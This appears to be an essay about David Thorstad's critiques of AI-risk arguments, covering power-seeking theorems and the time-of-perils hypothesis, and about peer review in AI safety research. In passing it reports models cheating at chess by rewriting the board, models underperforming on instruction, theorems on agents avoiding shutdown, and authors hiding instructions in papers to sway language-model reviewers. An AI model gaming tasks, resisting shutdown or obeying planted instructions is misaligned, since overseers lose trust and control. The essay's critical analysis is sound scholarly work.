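Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and helped to invent the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the earliest days of a field, when easy discoveries remain, cannot show that progress will stay fast. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

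Bostrom modeled the rate of AI improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system, and argued that the effort would be high and the difficulty low. Thorstad thinks most of Bostrom's examples are plausible but don't support an intelligence explosion. For instance, training a system on the whole Library of Congress would improve it, but humanity already has that library.

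Thorstad allows for fast growth early on, so he can accept that AI will speed up AI research for a while. But he denies that such growth will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people.

In a footnote to the paper, Thorstad thanks an anonymous referee for pressing him to address scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. By 2024, a paper on AI progress that ignored scaling laws would have had an obvious gap. But about three years passed between his decision to write a reply and the journal's acceptance, and AI changed a great deal in that time.

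### From useful power to catastrophe

In his preprint of June 2026, Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
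3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization. And wanting some money, or even robbing a bank, is not the same as trying to take over the world. The case for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad thinks people who make that case have mostly argued for something weaker.

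One common defence is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad agrees that they will fail to some degree, but argues that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalues green tea. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer to an ethical question and still act differently when pursuing a goal.

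Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical defence. Their model is a set of states that an agent can move between, each with a reward. The power of a state s measures how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

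Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers all the options of another, apart from a change of labels, the first has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Being shut down leaves an agent with a single option, so under most shuffles the agent does better to avoid it. For example, if shutdown has a reward of 3, two states in a room on the left have rewards of 2 each, and two in a room on the right have rewards of 1 each, the agent shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with one of the 1s, it goes right instead. They conjectured from results like this that the best strategies tend to involve accumulating resources at the expense of other agents.

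Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe depends on agents that would disempower humanity. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which may be kind. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales also does better if it stays switched on.

He also doubts that the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. Turner and colleagues could accept this, in which case engineers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see that Dreamland is just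 shutdown with more states. But then counting options, which the shutdown argument relied on, is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The remaining objection is that we can learn little about a particular agent's motives by shuffling rewards. Thorstad, for example, would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values would make him prefer a crime, but that doesn't make him likely to commit one. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training produces values at random.

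The premise-shifting objection is the most damaging because it holds however well training works. The point about motives holds only if training gets close enough to decent values, and Turner's model doesn't include training. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that disempowering humanity is worse than switching itself off. That may be true, but he gives little evidence that the system would act on that judgment.

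Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, which had passed review at NeurIPS. If his objections are right, the referees approved a paper whose mathematics was sound but whose wider conclusion did not follow from it. Turner and colleagues had labelled the step to accumulating resources as a conjecture, so the referees did not accept it as proved. Still, a reader who took the conference's approval as support for the whole argument would have been misled, and Thorstad found the gap by reading the argument.

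Thorstad's own critique has had less peer review than the paper it criticises. An earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), was a Global Priorities Institute working paper that raised five challenges and also examined Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The 2026 preprint contains a mistake that a referee might have caught, though it doesn't affect his argument. Among the theorems that build on Turner's 2021 model, Thorstad lists a 2020 handbook chapter on radical brain enhancement by Cody Turner (a different Turner) and Susan Schneider.

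### A rejected critique

Thorstad says that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems. By his account, the editor wrote that only a small part of the material counted as philosophy of computer science, and that the people it criticized wanted to look as if they were doing science. The editor worried that "publishing a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy to that appearance". Thorstad adds that leading journals most often reject his criticisms of effective altruism, as in this case, because referees or editors think the positions he criticizes are too poor to deserve a reply.

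This is his account of one letter, but it makes a lack of journal articles on an argument very hard to interpret. It may be that nobody submitted any, that the submissions were bad, or that the editor thought the subject belonged elsewhere or the argument was too bad even to refute. So defenders of the AI risk arguments cannot treat a lack of refereed rebuttals as a sign that experts have no answer, and Thorstad's side cannot treat a lack of refereed defences as a sign that the arguments failed, since an editor who won't print a critique for fear of dignifying its target is unlikely to give a defence a fair hearing.

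The letter also complicates Thorstad's view that peer review finds and improves good work. The editor seems to have agreed with him that the arguments were weak, but rejected his paper partly because publishing it might help the reputation of the people he was criticising. That has no bearing on whether the paper was sound. Specialists who think the arguments are nonsense may be right, but others can't check their reasons unless they publish them.

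Other journals have been more willing to publish papers on these arguments. *AI and Society* published Leonard Dung's argument that AI may disempower humanity in the near term. *Philosophical Studies*, which published Thorstad's paper on the singularity, also accepted Dmitri Gallow's paper on the limits of instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, in the same journal, Sharadin examines Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence and asks what it means for something to promote a goal.

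## How effective altruists and safety researchers reply

Philosophers and bloggers who reply to Thorstad by name mostly address his arguments about the singularity and the far future. The most practical defence of skipping peer review comes from safety researchers who were explaining how they work, not replying to him.

### Too slow for AI

Several safety researchers spoke to the journalist Celia Ford for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, 2025). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research group FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, said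 that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years wants to act rather than stand around writing.

Ford adds that peer review in computer science is often bad as well as slow. Reviewing is obligatory, difficult and unpaid, which helps explain why so many reviewers leave it to language models. ICML has had to ban authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favourable reviews from language models.

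Delay justifies posting a paper before review, but not skipping review. Machine learning researchers routinely post a preprint and then submit it, and safety researchers could do the same. Hilton's point is harder to answer, because a careful preprint takes about as long to write as a conference paper. But *AI 2027* and Carlsmith's report also took a lot of writing. Speed also matters much less for an argument like instrumental convergence, which appeared in a refereed journal in 2012, than for a test of a model that will soon be obsolete.

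The argument that peer review takes too long also depends on a disputed claim. Someone who skips it because they think human-level AI is two years away is relying on a forecast that probably wasn't peer reviewed either. The months saved may matter a great deal if the forecast is right, but the author has given up one chance to learn why it might be wrong.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoid its venues. According to Transformer, he reported three common answers in a 2023 LessWrong post: everyone they want to talk to already works with them, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy and nobody wants to. Only the last relates to speed. The first is close to Thorstad's complaint, since researchers who only want to talk to colleagues will not hear from independent experts.

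Ford discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She reports that since January 2024 it has also put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Ford still concludes that the field's ideas aren't getting the scrutiny they deserve, although Thorstad would expect that money to make her article less critical.

### Vetting by colleagues

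Another reply is that effective altruists check their work thoroughly without journals. The team that built the AI Alignment Forum believed that an online forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review than a journal. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says he used to wonder whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, including the idea that AI is a major existential risk, but getting to know its leaders reassured him. He says that more than a decade of full-time work went into *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism, and that many smart people discuss such ideas before anyone publishes them. He now treats remarks in talks by MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers who helped found the movement, as the considered views of experts.

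This is useful testimony about two people, but readers can't check it, and Bentham's Bulldog isn't independent, because he works for Forethought, a research group that publishes some of MacAskill's research. He also cites Ord's publications in mathematics, computer science and philosophy as part of his evidence that Ord is brilliant, so he too relies on the academic record to decide whom to trust. Thorstad's answer about circulated drafts also applies here, since friendly readers can't reject anything.

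Some people who know the forums well also have doubts about informal review. In *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), the founders of a new journal for alignment research say that online publication is extremely fast and that a few papers attract deep scrutiny, but they call the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible". They say that work often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. Popularity is a poor way to choose what to check, because a paper may be popular just because readers find it agreeable, while an important error may be in a paper that few people read.

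The Alignment Forum screens authors rather than individual papers. Authors must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This screening probably keeps out a lot of nonsense. It also gives people who already agree with one another some control over who joins them.

Inside the AI companies, reviewers can often block a paper. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through drafts, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. A former researcher there said that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. So the power to reject does little good unless the reviewers are also independent. Companies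 may be suppressing evidence of danger while forums amplify it, so the bias here is the opposite of the one that worries Thorstad.

### A small chance of enormous stakes

Thorstad's sharpest recent exchange with effective altruists is about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall and stay low. To see why the hypothesis matters, suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century, and that each century it survives has value v. Removing this century's risk entirely is then worth exactly v, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20 per cent, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but also a shorter expected future.

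If the risk were 20 per cent this century and 0.002 per cent in every later one, humanity could expect about 50,000 more centuries after surviving this one, and removing this century's risk would be worth about 10,000v. The case for prioritising the far future depends heavily on a drop in risk like this one.

Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in the post "Rule high stakes in, not out" that they don't have to be conclusive, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In the example above, 1 per cent of 10,000v is 100v, still a hundred times the value on the constant-risk model. Chappell argued that to rule out high stakes, Thorstad would have to show that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

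Bentham's Bulldog used much larger numbers, starting from a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, which gives an expected 10⁴⁸. On these numbers, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ lives in expectation, and dividing that by a hundred to allow for Thorstad's objections would hardly matter.

Thorstad (2025) calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. A defender makes it by giving an implausible claim a modest probability without offering much new evidence. He answers with a "time of carols" hypothesis, in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, and since they can't all be true, most must have tiny probabilities.

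The versions of the time of perils that support the highest estimates combine several strong claims, as Thorstad describes them:

- existential risk is now something like 10 to 20 per cent a century;
- it will fall quickly and dramatically within a few centuries;
- it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude;
- it will stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

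Thorstad says it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1 per cent, or even 10⁻¹⁵. He adds that each use of the gambit reduces the expected value. A defender who settles for a 1 per cent chance on each of five independent points divides that value by ten billion. Three days after publishing his post about future populations, Bentham's Bulldog used the same reasoning to argue that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as a fanatic. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently huge benefit outweighs a certain smaller one.

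Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that longtermists don't need to rely on tiny chances. They suggested that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, and pointed out that people wear cycle helmets against smaller risks. Thorstad replies that the chance of the best outcomes is far lower once the calculation includes doubts about the time of perils hypothesis and about the ethical theory.

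Chappell complained in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, with the 1 per cent as an illustration, and wasn't trying to persuade anyone who thought the true probability was negligible. He had also allowed for the carols objection by making an exception for cases in which opposite possibilities cancel out. He thought it unfair to accuse him of ignoring an argument for a negligible probability when the paper he was answering had only called the case inconclusive.

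Chappell is right that "probably false" is not enough to defeat an argument from expected value, and he has a good case that Thorstad misread him. But that doesn't settle what probability to use, and Thorstad is right that someone who wants to act on a probability of 1 per cent has to defend it. One commenter thought the real dispute must be over this probability, and would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000.

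Thorstad and Chappell disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad places it on anyone who makes a strong claim about the future. Chappell replies that this is unfair because it treats Thorstad's own starting probabilities, some of which Chappell finds extreme, as the default. Chappell expects anyone who wants to change another person's mind to supply the argument, whichever side they are on.

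Publishing the exchange in a journal would not have settled this. A referee might have made Chappell defend the 1 per cent and made Thorstad say how low he would put the figure, but two good referees could easily disagree about who bears the burden of proof. An editor could have caught the misreading. But Thorstad's essay first appeared on his own blog, and Chappell's complaint is a comment on a copy that an unconnected account posted to the EA Forum, where nobody can require Thorstad to reply.

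### A reply in academic form

In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson try to meet Thorstad's standard. They answer recent philosophical critics of the singularity hypothesis, among whom Thorstad is prominent. Kirk-Giannini is a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark who held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety in 2023, and Davidson works at Forethought.

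One reply distinguishes a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but much easier to defend. It also uses evidence about progress in machine learning, and a new mathematical model, to argue that even the strong growth assumptions are plausible. This second argument directly contradicts Thorstad, but the first may be compatible with his conclusion, because he already allows for a period of fast growth.

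Kirk-Giannini announced the paper in July 2025. He wanted to publish it in a journal, but it doesn't seem to have appeared in one yet. The prospect of peer review had already changed what he and Davidson wrote. He told EA Forum readers that, because it was an academic paper, they couldn't use arguments that relied on probabilities they had made up without published evidence.

Forum readers then did some of the referees' work. One checked the paper against a study it cited and found that the lower end of a confidence interval should have been 0.82, not 0.082. The same reader questioned the main estimate, and Kirk-Giannini admitted he had taken it from the wrong column of a table. The reader also objected to the assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research they do, since copies of one system would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that human-level copies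 could retrain and develop new ideas, and kept the assumption as approximately right. Few journal referees are this careful. But Kirk-Giannini already admired this reader's earlier work on *AI 2027*, and most forum posts don't attract such a reader.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a preprint, gives further evidence that effective altruists can criticise their own side's work. Many recent models assume that AI capability A grows at the rate

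dA/dt = kAʳ

If r is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the model that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For instance, if capability A grows at a rate of A × log(A), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date.

Ord also considers how long an AI system takes to produce its improved successor. If each round of improvement takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, however large each improvement is. Capability can therefore reach infinity by that date only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could shorten them that far.

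This helps Thorstad against the most extreme models, but not against the weaker worry. Ord points out that if AI made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year, which could be dangerous enough. The people he thanks for discussions include Davidson, whose models he criticises. Six of his 35 references are reports on Forethought's website. Thorstad worries about this sort of inward citation, although Ord cites some of the reports to correct their approach.

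### Safety researchers who agree with him

Some of the best criticism of unrefereed work comes from people who take AI risk seriously. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examined research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. As far as they could tell in July 2025, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been through formal peer review.

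They compare this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers collected such anecdotes without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

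Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in the work on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They treated this as a warning that models might hide their abilities, but it may only show that models follow instructions. In another, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but some of the unexpected moves they counted as cheating may have been bad play. That objection is weaker for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, than for DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 8 per cent.

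Summerfield and colleagues mostly recommend better experiments, with clear hypotheses, control conditions and counts of how often a behaviour occurs. Referees can ask for these, but they don't always. *Science*, a leading refereed journal, published the first report on Washoe in 1969, and its referees didn't catch the mistake. Terrace corrected it ten years later in the same journal, with negative results based on careful counting.

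*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the EA Forum, objects to the use of stories and improvised models in place of evidence. Its main examples are *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The post's author has reviewed for computer science conferences and thinks that peer review removes the worst papers, but added in January 2026 that a study doesn't always need it before publication, and that it matters more whether the results survive wider scrutiny and replication. This standard is more lenient than Thorstad's and fits the studies of peer review better.

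The best reply to both of them came from a reader in the comments, who argued that doing nothing about AI is also a decision. Policymakers should therefore use whatever evidence they have, discounted for its quality, rather than demand a standard that nobody can meet in time. The same reader said that supporters of AI safety often fail to discount enough. The post's author answered that donors can instead give to causes with firmer evidence.

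Another commenter argued that failures in academic research are a reason for more checking. The commenter thought that referees would have made the *AI 2027* team say from the start that their conclusions rested on their own judgement, but that a journal would probably not have published the work.

### Attempts at repair

Summerfield and colleagues praise safety researchers for releasing data and code that let others replicate their results, but few people seem to be replicating them. A reader with experience of both academia and effective altruism, commenting on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, called METR's studies great first forays but said they had seen barely any follow-up by other researchers.

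Funders can also pay for reviews, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith's report. But a funder can ignore the reviews, and Thorstad says Open Philanthropy did not always act on unenthusiastic ones. The economist David Reinstein runs The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public. He has also announced an early prototype for exploring the cruxes in EA Forum and LessWrong posts, including the authors' statements of what would change their minds. This could give critics like Thorstad more definite claims to answer than a chat log does.

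The most ambitious attempt at peer review is the Alignment Journal, which its founders announced in March 2026 in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*. On the journal's blog, they called peer review "a crucial public good". In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. It pays reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format, which answers much of the complaint about speed.

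The Alignment Journal's senior editors include the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and its advisers include the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The founders promised "attributed" review, which suggests they will credit reviewers by name. Thorstad would object to naming them, but the journal's reviewers, unlike Carlsmith's, report to editors who can reject a paper. By late October the journal had at least one paper under review, on controlling AI agents that may be misaligned, so it is too early to judge how strict it will be.

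The new alignment journal may help least with the writing that Thorstad complains about most. A reader asked under *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* whether it would take very speculative philosophy, and the discussion turned to how hard such work would be to review. Jess Riedel, a physicist who helped found the journal, said its scope would depend on finding good editors in each field. Riedel also thought it "a bit perilous" for a new technical journal to publish in fields with less objective criteria, because even a slight appearance of softness could hurt it at the start.
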